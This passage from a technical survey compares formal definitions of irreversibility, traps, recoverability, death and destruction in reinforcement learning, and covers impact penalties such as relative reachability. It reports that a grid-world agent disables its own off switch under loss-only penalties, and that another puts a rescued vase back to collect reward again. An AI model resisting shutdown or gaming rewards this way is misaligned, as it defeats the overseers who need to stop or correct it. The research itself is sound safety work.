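| 0.9999^t | any | 46,050 | 0.01 |
| e^(−√t)/√t | 10,000 | about 940 | 0.33 |
| e^(−√t)/√t | 1,000,000 | about 9,200 | 0.05 |
| e^(−√t)/√t | 100,000,000 | about 92,000 | 0.005 |

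Under the last discount function, the loss shrinks to zero and the MDP is recoverable, even though the door does not improve between step 10,000 and step 100,000,000. Recoverability in this sense therefore depends on both the environment and the discount function.

Value-stability compares the time needed to recover with the time already spent, and this condition compares it with the horizon. An environment can therefore meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, an environment is value-stable if an agent normally receives a reward of 1 per step but needs √k steps without reward to make up for k bad ones. With weights e^(−√t)/√t, it is not recoverable, because the horizon also grows as √t and a recovery after t bad steps uses up about 39% of the remaining weight however large t is. It becomes recoverable if the horizon grows faster, for example as t^(3/4). If undoing k bad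 steps takes k steps, every horizon that grows more slowly than t is too short.

Leike and colleagues introduced the condition to connect asymptotic optimality with sublinear regret. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy approaches the best value still available after its own history. An agent stuck in a trap can meet this definition, because nothing better is available to it. If the environment is recoverable and the discount weights are positive and decreasing, with a horizon that grows more slowly than t, then an agent that is asymptotically optimal on average also has regret that grows more slowly than time.

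### Losses that pass the test

For a finite MDP with decreasing weights and a growing horizon, we can restate the condition in terms of the value-preserving actions from the section on traps. As the horizon grows, V* approaches the optimal gain of the current state. The condition holds if every action the agent could ever take preserves the expected optimal gain, because all policies then leave the agent with the same expected optimal gain. It fails if even one reachable action lowers the expected optimal gain, because a policy that takes this action causes a permanent loss that another policy avoids. Recoverability therefore classifies whole environments, without identifying which actions to avoid.

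It also passes any environment in which the agent cannot avoid ruin. With the machine that must break, the careful operator and the reckless one both end up with a broken machine, so the difference between them shrinks to zero. After 10,000 steps of gentle use, the probability that the machine still works is about 0.005%. This doesn't depend on the horizon, so the machine passes even with γ = 0.99, which is not true of two rooms joined by a door that always opens. The machine is also value-stable, because the best long-run average is 0 and an agent that takes over late can match that.

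Because Leike and colleagues define recoverability with expected values, the environment with the permanent gamble from the section on random outcomes also counts as recoverable, even though the gamble may leave the agent with nothing. The expected value of V* is 0.5 whether the agent takes the certain 0.5 per step or tosses the coin that gives it 1 or 0 per step forever.

Ryabko and Hutter's definitions exclude this gamble. They apply only to environments where some policy's long-run average is certain and, with probability 1, no other policy does better in the long run. Here the gamble beats the certain payment with probability 1/2, and the gamble's average is uncertain. Ryabko and Hutter mention expected values as a possible extension.

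### Hidden states and visible rewards

Leike and colleagues remark, without giving a proof, that every weakly communicating POMDP with finitely many states is recoverable if the effective horizon grows without limit. Leike (2016) repeats the remark in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, also without a proof.

Taken literally, it needs a further assumption even when the agent sees the state. Suppose an entrance hall has one door to room A and one to room B. After leaving the hall, the agent has to change rooms at every step, earning 1 in room A and 0 in room B. This MDP is weakly communicating, and the long-run average reward is 1/2 whichever door the agent takes. But suppose the discount function gives weight only to even-numbered steps. The agent leaves the hall on step 1, so its choice of door determines whether it earns 1 or 0 on every weighted step, however long the horizon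 is. If the weights decrease steadily, as Leike and colleagues assume for their regret theorem, the importance of any single step vanishes and the problem disappears.

The remark also depends on the agent seeing its rewards, as it always does in their model. If the rewards were hidden, the clock from the previous section would be a counterexample. The remark is plausible when rewards are visible and the weights are decreasing. The learner of Even-Dar and colleagues approaches the optimal average in every connected POMDP, so no history can leave the agent permanently worse off. This holds even with states that are transient under every policy, because the agent eventually leaves them.

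Ryabko and Hutter's own result for POMDPs requires more. Some policy must visit every hidden state infinitely often, and every reward that can occur at all must have positive probability in every state under every action, so the agent can never rule out a hidden state from a single reward. Under these conditions they derive value-stability with a loss d that stays constant as k grows.

The ordinary clock with visible rewards doesn't meet the condition on rewards, because a right guess always earns 1 and a wrong one always earns 0. It is still value-stable, since one guess is enough to find the bit again after a nap. The clock would meet the condition only if its rewards were less informative. For example, a right guess could earn 1 with probability 0.9, and a wrong guess or a nap could earn 1 with probability 0.1. An agent that has lost count would then need several guesses to recover.

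Their result also relies on visible rewards. If we hide the rewards of this noisy clock, the probabilities in the condition stay the same, but one nap permanently lowers the agent's best expected average from 0.9 to 0.5.

### Death as the end of percepts

The definitions so far assume that the environment always sends another percept. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, drop this assumption. They allow the probabilities of the possible next percepts to add up to less than 1, and interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies at that step:

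L(h, a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h, a)

On the delivery robot's fast route, for example, the probabilities would add up to 0.99 for each trip. A policy chooses an action only after receiving a percept, so when no percept comes, the agent never acts again.

For an agent that maximises value, this kind of death is provably equivalent to entering an absorbing state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Any policy has the same value in both models, because a missing reward and a reward of 0 both add nothing to the total. The agent therefore behaves as if death had a value of 0, even though the model specifies no reward for it.

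That makes the zero point of the reward scale matter. In an ordinary MDP with an infinite horizon, subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which policies are best. Suppose an agent can earn 0.8 per step forever or jump off a cliff and die. Death lowers its value from 0.8 to 0 and is a trap. If we subtract 1 from all rewards, staying alive is worth −0.2 per step and death is still worth 0, so the agent does best by jumping. Martin and colleagues prove in general that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death under non-negative rewards whenever some other action has positive value, and seeks certain death under negative rewards whenever it can.

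The shift also changes whether the environment counts as recoverable. With the original rewards, the cliff is an avoidable trap, so the environment is not recoverable. After the subtraction, V* is 0 for a dead agent. It is also 0 for a living agent if the cliff is always within reach, because the agent can jump at once. Every history then has the same value, so the environment counts as recoverable. Someone who models death as an explicit absorbing state can prevent this by choosing that state's reward and shifting it along with the others.

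An agent can't learn from its own death. Suppose it starts out thinking it equally likely that each step carries a 1% risk of death and that there is no risk. After surviving 500 steps, it should favour the no-risk hypothesis by about 150 to 1, even if the risk is real, because only surviving agents update their beliefs. Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this for AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some weight to every computable environment and more to simpler ones. AIXI's estimate of the risk of death along the path it takes tends to zero, whatever the true risk is. It can still believe that a different action would kill it, because surviving without taking that action gives it no evidence that the action is safe.

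### Destroyed or incapacitated

Death is one way for an agent to be destroyed, and Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the definition of destruction open. They mention two possible definitions: all future rewards are 0, or future observations and rewards no longer depend on the agent's actions. A broken machine meets both. The delivery van parked at the depot meets only the second, because it earns 1 per step whatever it does. An agent that has walked into the building of a hundred rooms is in a trap but meets neither definition.

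Cohen and colleagues point out that any simple definition of destruction will have exceptions. For example, an agent might arrange for a copy of itself to run on another machine before the original stops receiving rewards, and it is debatable whether that agent has been destroyed. They therefore treat destruction as a set of histories that someone could specify in principle, such as all the histories for which a particular person would be at least 90% likely to agree that the agent looks destroyed.

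Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its destruction has become inaccessible. An event is accessible infinitely often if there are a computable policy, a recognisable kind of situation that keeps coming up, a number of steps k and a fixed ε > 0 such that following the policy for k steps from any such situation brings about the event with probability above ε. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible. The term "incapacitated" suits a person or an autopilot, which would have to lose a great deal of freedom before it could no longer destroy itself, but, as Cohen and colleagues note, it doesn't suit a chess program, which never had that ability.

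Because ε is fixed, the definition of "incapacitated" also gives an odd result when a danger fades over time. Suppose one action destroys the agent with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. The chance of destruction within any fixed number of steps eventually falls below any ε, so destruction becomes inaccessible and the agent counts as incapacitated. Yet an agent that always takes this action is certain to be destroyed, because these probabilities sum to infinity.

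Cohen and colleagues use the two terms in a theorem about strongly asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best value still available. They prove that if the true environment doesn't offer nearly maximal reward forever, such an agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

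This is because the agent can never stop experimenting. For any course of action and any number n, some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the agent has tried that course n times, then gives the maximal reward forever. The agent can't rule this out without an nth try, so it tries every course of action infinitely often. If each try of a dangerous course destroys the agent with probability at least ε > 0, it is certain to be destroyed eventually, as the delivery robot is if it keeps taking the fast route.

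## Which definition captures which kind of irreversible catastrophe?

An event can meet one of the definitions in the earlier sections and fail another. Six small models show where the definitions differ. In all six, the reward at each step is between 0 and 1.

- An archive burns. A clerk earns 1 per step whether or not the archive exists, and can set fire to it at any time.
- A robot breaks for good. It earns 1 per step while it works and nothing afterwards, and it can avoid breaking forever.
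- Recovery takes about two million steps. The agent is in the 20-step corridor, where only the far end gives a reward.
- A machine must fail. This is the machine with a fast speed and a gentle one but no off switch.
- An agent loses knowledge. This is the flipping bit with hidden rewards, where a single nap makes the agent lose count.
- A grave harm goes uncounted. A factory earns 1 per step whether or not it has poisoned the groundwater, and can poison it at any time.

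The table uses Kosoy's criterion, by which a model has a trap if some action lowers the best long-run average the agent can expect. The last column uses the history-based condition from the previous section, with decreasing discount weights and a growing horizon.

| Case | Not communicating | Infinite diameter | Large span | Trap | Recoverability fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive burns | yes | yes | no (0) | no | no |
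| Robot breaks for good | yes | yes | no (0) | yes | yes |
| Two-million-step recovery | no | no | yes (2,097,150) | no | no |
| Machine that must fail | yes | yes | yes (1,000) | no | no |
| Lost knowledge, hidden bit as state | no | no | no (0) | no | no |
| Lost knowledge, belief as state | yes | yes | no (0) | yes | yes |
| Uncounted harm | yes | yes | no (0) | no | no |

The first two columns always agree in finite models and can differ only in infinite ones, such as the one where the walker drifts inward and always returns to 0 but may start arbitrarily far away. Both definitions flag the archive and the robot alike. Neither flags the corridor, although an agent with only 10,000 steps left that steps back from the far end will probably never reach it again.

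The span doesn't capture the broken robot because it measures only temporary losses. We can fix this by also measuring the gap between the highest and lowest optimal gain. The gap is 1 for the robot, 1/2 for the agent that loses count, and 0 in the other cases. A positive gap doesn't prove that a trap exists, though, because the good and bad states may never have been connected.

The last two columns agree because, with these discount weights, recoverability fails in a finite model exactly when some action the agent could ever take lowers the best long-run average it can expect. Both definitions therefore miss the permanent gamble from the section on random outcomes, which can leave the agent with nothing forever but doesn't lower the expected value. They also miss the machine example, because the machine eventually breaks whether its owner is careful or careless; only the span measures the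 value of careful use.

The first and last rows are identical because their models differ only in their labels. Each model has two states, a one-way transition between them and a reward of 1 per step throughout. Any definition based only on transitions and rewards that flags the groundwater model must therefore also flag the archive model.

Under a value-based definition, the wrong action can even count as entering a trap. Suppose the factory earns 0.9 per step with clean groundwater and 1 after it starts dumping waste. Permanently sealing the waste pipe lowers the best long-run average from 1 to 0.9, so sealing it counts as entering a trap but poisoning the groundwater does not.

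### The same world under different descriptions

In the two-room example with p = 1, the door always opens and the diameter is 1. If the modeller records the step number as well as the room, the agent can go from (A, 7) only to (A, 8) or (B, 8), and it never returns to (A, 7). The model now has infinitely many states, all transient, and an infinite diameter, but the agent can still walk back and forth between the rooms.

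A counter can also be a natural part of the task. Baumann and colleagues contrast a controller that keeps the water in a tank near a target level with a robot that should cover as much distance as possible. The water level can settle into a stable pattern, but the robot's total distance should keep growing. If the robot's state includes that distance, the robot never returns to an earlier state after it moves, even if it drives in circles.

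Smaller changes to the counter give other verdicts:

| What the modeller records | Class of the model | Diameter |
|---|---|---|
| Room only | communicating | 1 |
| Room and hour of the day, one step per hour | communicating | 24 |
| Room and a counter that stops at 1,000 | weakly communicating | infinite |
| Room and a counter that never stops | not communicating | infinite |

The diameter in the second row is 24 because an agent in room A at noon needs a full day to be in room B at noon. In the third row, the agent passes through the states for the first thousand steps once and never returns to them. The span is 1 in every row, and none of the models has a trap, because the step number doesn't affect how much reward the agent can get. Value-based definitions therefore don't have this problem.

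Any of these definitions can fail to identify a catastrophe if the model merges the states before and after it. Suppose a museum earns 1 per step while an original painting hangs on its wall and 0.2 while a copy hangs there, but the model records only whether the wall is bare. If someone burns the original and hangs up the copy, the model returns to the state "painting on the wall". The model's reward for that state is some average over past visits, perhaps 0.6. The best long-run average therefore appears to be 0.6 both before and after the fire, when it has actually fallen from 1 to 0.2.

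For "irreversible" to mean what people intend, a state description must keep every difference that affects later rewards or transitions, which the museum's doesn't. It should also leave out differences that nobody would mind, such as the step number. Merging any two states in which the same actions always lead to the same future rewards removes the step number, because the agent's prospects are the same in (A, 7) as in (A, 8). But it also merges the burnt archive with the intact one and the poisoned groundwater with the clean. The model's rewards and transitions give no reason to keep the groundwater and drop the step number, so someone has to decide which losses matter.

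Researchers in automated planning make part of this choice explicit by defining reversibility relative to a chosen set of states. For example, locking a door is reversible in states where the agent holds the key, but may not be in others. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) describes a general framework by Morak and colleagues that uses this kind of definition. STRIPS is a planning language in which a state is a list of facts that are true.

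Plaut and colleagues expect that a real agent will never see exactly the same state twice, so they represent states as points in space and assume that an action known to be safe at one point is nearly as safe at nearby points. The problem of describing states then becomes one of choosing how to measure the distance between them. In their example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable encoding would have to place the two spots far apart.

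### Counting lost options instead of lost reward

Some researchers leave the task's reward out of the definition and measure how many states the agent can no longer reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, want an agent to carry a box across a room without breaking a vase that its reward function doesn't mention. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

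R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ_r^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ_r = 1, R(x; y) is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

They then compare the current state s_t with a baseline state s′_t, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states:

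d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

The agent's reward at each step is reduced by β·d, where the designer chooses β.

Suppose the baseline is room A, p = 0, and an agent crosses from A to B. With γ_r = 1, the agent can no longer reach A but can still reach B, so d = (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If p = 0.01 instead, it can always get back eventually, so d = 0. Lowering γ_r to 0.99 makes slow returns count as partial losses. With p still 0.01, R(B; A) is about 0.50 and d is about 0.25. In each case, d is the same in both versions of the example because it doesn't depend on the task's reward.

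A simpler measure, 1 − R(s_t; s′_t), looks only at whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. It can't distinguish a small irreversible change from a large one. Suppose a shelf holds three vases and the state records which of them are intact, which makes eight states. With γ_r = 1 and all three intact in the baseline, the two measures give:

| Vases broken | States out of reach | Simpler measure | Relative reachability |
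|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.875 |

The relative reachability penalty grows with the damage, but each additional broken vase adds only half as much as the one before. On a shelf of ten, breaking the last vase adds less than 0.001, so an agent that has already broken nine has almost no reason to spare the tenth.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures on a learning agent in small grid worlds. In one, the agent must move a box to reach its goal. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, and a slightly longer one pushes it aside. The agent can't undo either push exactly, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of the box. With the simpler measure, the agent pushed the box into the corner whichever baseline they used, but with relative reachability it took the longer route.

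Applied to the six cases with γ_r = 1 and doing nothing as the baseline, relative reachability gives 0.5 for the archive, the robot and the groundwater. For the agent that loses count, it gives 0 if the states are the values of the hidden bit and 2/3 if they are the three beliefs. For an agent that steps back from the far end of the corridor, it gives 0. With γ_r = 0.99, the corridor value rises only to about 0.05, because just one of the 21 states has become harder to reach.

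If we take gentle use of the machine as the baseline, an early breakdown counts as a loss only until the gently used machine would also have broken.

### Harmless changes

Relative reachability treats the archive and the groundwater alike, even though it doesn't depend on the task's reward. It flags the groundwater only because it flags every lasting change, wanted or not, including breaking eggs to make an omelette or a customer eating a meal.

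This becomes a practical problem if the baseline is the starting state. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. When the agent used relative reachability with the starting state as the baseline, it took the dish off, because the customer would otherwise have eaten the sushi and made every state with uneaten sushi unreachable.

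One of Krakovna and colleagues' replies is to weigh the penalty against the task reward. If an omelette is worth 50, walking around a vase reduces the reward by 1, and an irreversible change carries a penalty of 5, the agent breaks the eggs but spares the vase. This works only if the reward outweighs the penalty for wanted changes but not for unwanted ones.

Another reply is to compare the results of the agent's actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer has a reason to interfere. But this baseline can create a different bad incentive. In a third grid world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. With γ_r below 1, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

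To prevent this, they compare the agent's last action with doing nothing at that step alone, and follow the consequences of both. The agent gets one penalty for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. But the penalty now depends on what doing nothing leads to. If a driving agent on a winding road did nothing, it would crash and spill any coffee in the car, so it gets no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving.

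They also suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. With weights, the measure could count the groundwater but not the archive, and the tenth vase could keep some value. But the weights would then depend on a judgement about which losses matter, and the measure was meant to avoid needing that judgement.

An alternative measure, called attainable utility, averages how much the agent's action changes the best value it could achieve under each of a set of auxiliary reward functions. Krakovna and colleagues attribute it to Turner and colleagues. The measure avoids counting states, but someone still has to choose the reward functions. Burning the archive counts as a loss only if some of those rewards depend on the archive. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019) also rejects world states as the basis for measuring impact.

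It also matters whether a measure counts only losses or every change. Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent that could disable its own off switch, using doing nothing as the baseline. The agent disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses of reachability or attainable utility, but not when it also covered gains. Disabling the switch keeps the agent running and so gives it more options, which a penalty on lost options does not count.

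Empowerment, which measures how strongly an agent's actions can influence the future state, can miss a loss. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it could stay the same if the agent replaced the sushi with a vase, because the agent would lose one set of reachable states and gain another. Relative reachability avoids this because new options don't offset lost ones.

### Learning reversibility from experience

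Krakovna and colleagues compute reachability between all pairs of states, which they say is impractical beyond small grid worlds. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) instead trains a model to put randomly chosen events from an agent's past in chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, something irreversible probably happens between them. For example, a vase is never broken first and intact later. Nobody needs to label the examples, because the recordings already contain the correct order.

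This method's results depend on how the recorded agent behaved. If the agent never tries the door in room B, A always comes before B, even if the door would have opened at once. Short recordings have a similar effect. Suppose p = 0.01, and each recording lasts 20 steps and begins with the agent crossing to B. Even if the agent then tries the door at every step, it gets back to A in about 17% of the recordings.

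The step counter is also a problem here. If every image shows a clock with the date and time, the model can use it to order all events perfectly, so every action would look irreversible.

*Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) proposed an earlier measure of this kind. It assigns each state s a number h(s) for some reference policy, such as acting at random, and measures the directed reachability of s′ from s as h(s′) − h(s). Like the ordering method, it describes what happens under a particular policy, whereas R(x; y) uses the best policy for each pair of states.

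*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the ordering method for judging reversibility within a fixed time window and for applying a single threshold to all states and actions. It replaces the ordering task with a running estimate of how often the agent gets back within K steps, and adds an explicit way to roll back harmful moves. The designer still has to choose K. With p = 0.01, an agent that has just crossed to B has a 10% chance of getting back within 10 steps and a 63% chance within 100, and is almost certain to get back within 1,000.

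Unlike most of the definitions in the table, this one flags the corridor, because an agent that steps back from the far end has only about a 0.5% chance of returning within 10,000 steps. But the definition can't distinguish the corridor from a permanent loss unless K is in the millions. It also flags the archive, because the estimate doesn't depend on whether the agent would want to return.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) presents a benchmark that measures reversibility on a scale for agents that learn without resets. A scale fits the corridor better than a yes-or-no classification, but a low reversibility score doesn't make the change harmful.

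### "Catastrophe" in words and in the model

Plaut and colleagues use "catastrophe" for any irreparable error, such as a crash that a self-driving car can't make up for by driving superbly afterwards. They describe the term as conceptual and informal. Their formal model, which they call a multichain MDP, has no resets, and some states may be unreachable from others.

In this model, a catastrophe shows up as regret that grows in proportion to time, because a mentor who started in the same state keeps receiving reward that the agent can no longer get. The model doesn't label any state as catastrophic.

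Before reaching this model, they use another in which μ_t(s, a) is the chance that action a in state s avoids catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. The product of these chances over all steps is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. They also consider the sum of the shortfalls compared with the mentor, which they interpret as the "total amount of irreversible damage".

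The two measures can rank agents differently. Suppose the mentor takes no risks, one agent takes a single 50% risk, and another takes a 1% risk fifty times. The shortfalls add up to 0.5 for both agents, but the first has a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the second has a 61% chance.

Because the final model leaves catastrophe undefined, nobody has to list the disasters in advance. The agent learns only from the mentor's actions and never sees its reward, so it behaves the same way whatever the reward function is. The bound on regret therefore holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, including one that gives 1 for each step with clean groundwater. If the mentor never poisons the groundwater, the share of time steps with poisoned groundwater must shrink towards zero as the time horizon grows. So the guarantee covers harms that the factory's own reward function leaves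 out, provided that the state records them and the assumption about similar states holds.

But linear regret doesn't distinguish serious losses from trivial ones. An agent that permanently loses 1% of its income also accumulates regret in proportion to time, just more slowly than if it had died. A terrible event that affects the reward on only one step adds at most 1 to the regret, so the modeller has to represent the harm as a lasting state. And the agent incurs no regret for poisoning the groundwater if the mentor does so too.

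Plaut and colleagues add that their model leaves out learning from bad but survivable experiences, such as becoming more careful about food after food poisoning. They also call their bounds barely sublinear when states have many dimensions. With ten dimensions, the main factor in the bound is T^(21/22), or about 530,000 for a million steps, so the bound guarantees little for a run of that length.

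Cohen and colleagues define the harmful event directly, without using a reward or a set of states. Their theorem about destruction, from the previous section, holds for any event that can be described as a set of histories. Under its conditions, the agent eventually either burns the archive or loses access to that outcome, and the same is true of poisoning the groundwater. The theorem requires only that the set of histories exists, but someone building an agent to avoid the event would have to specify which histories belong to it.
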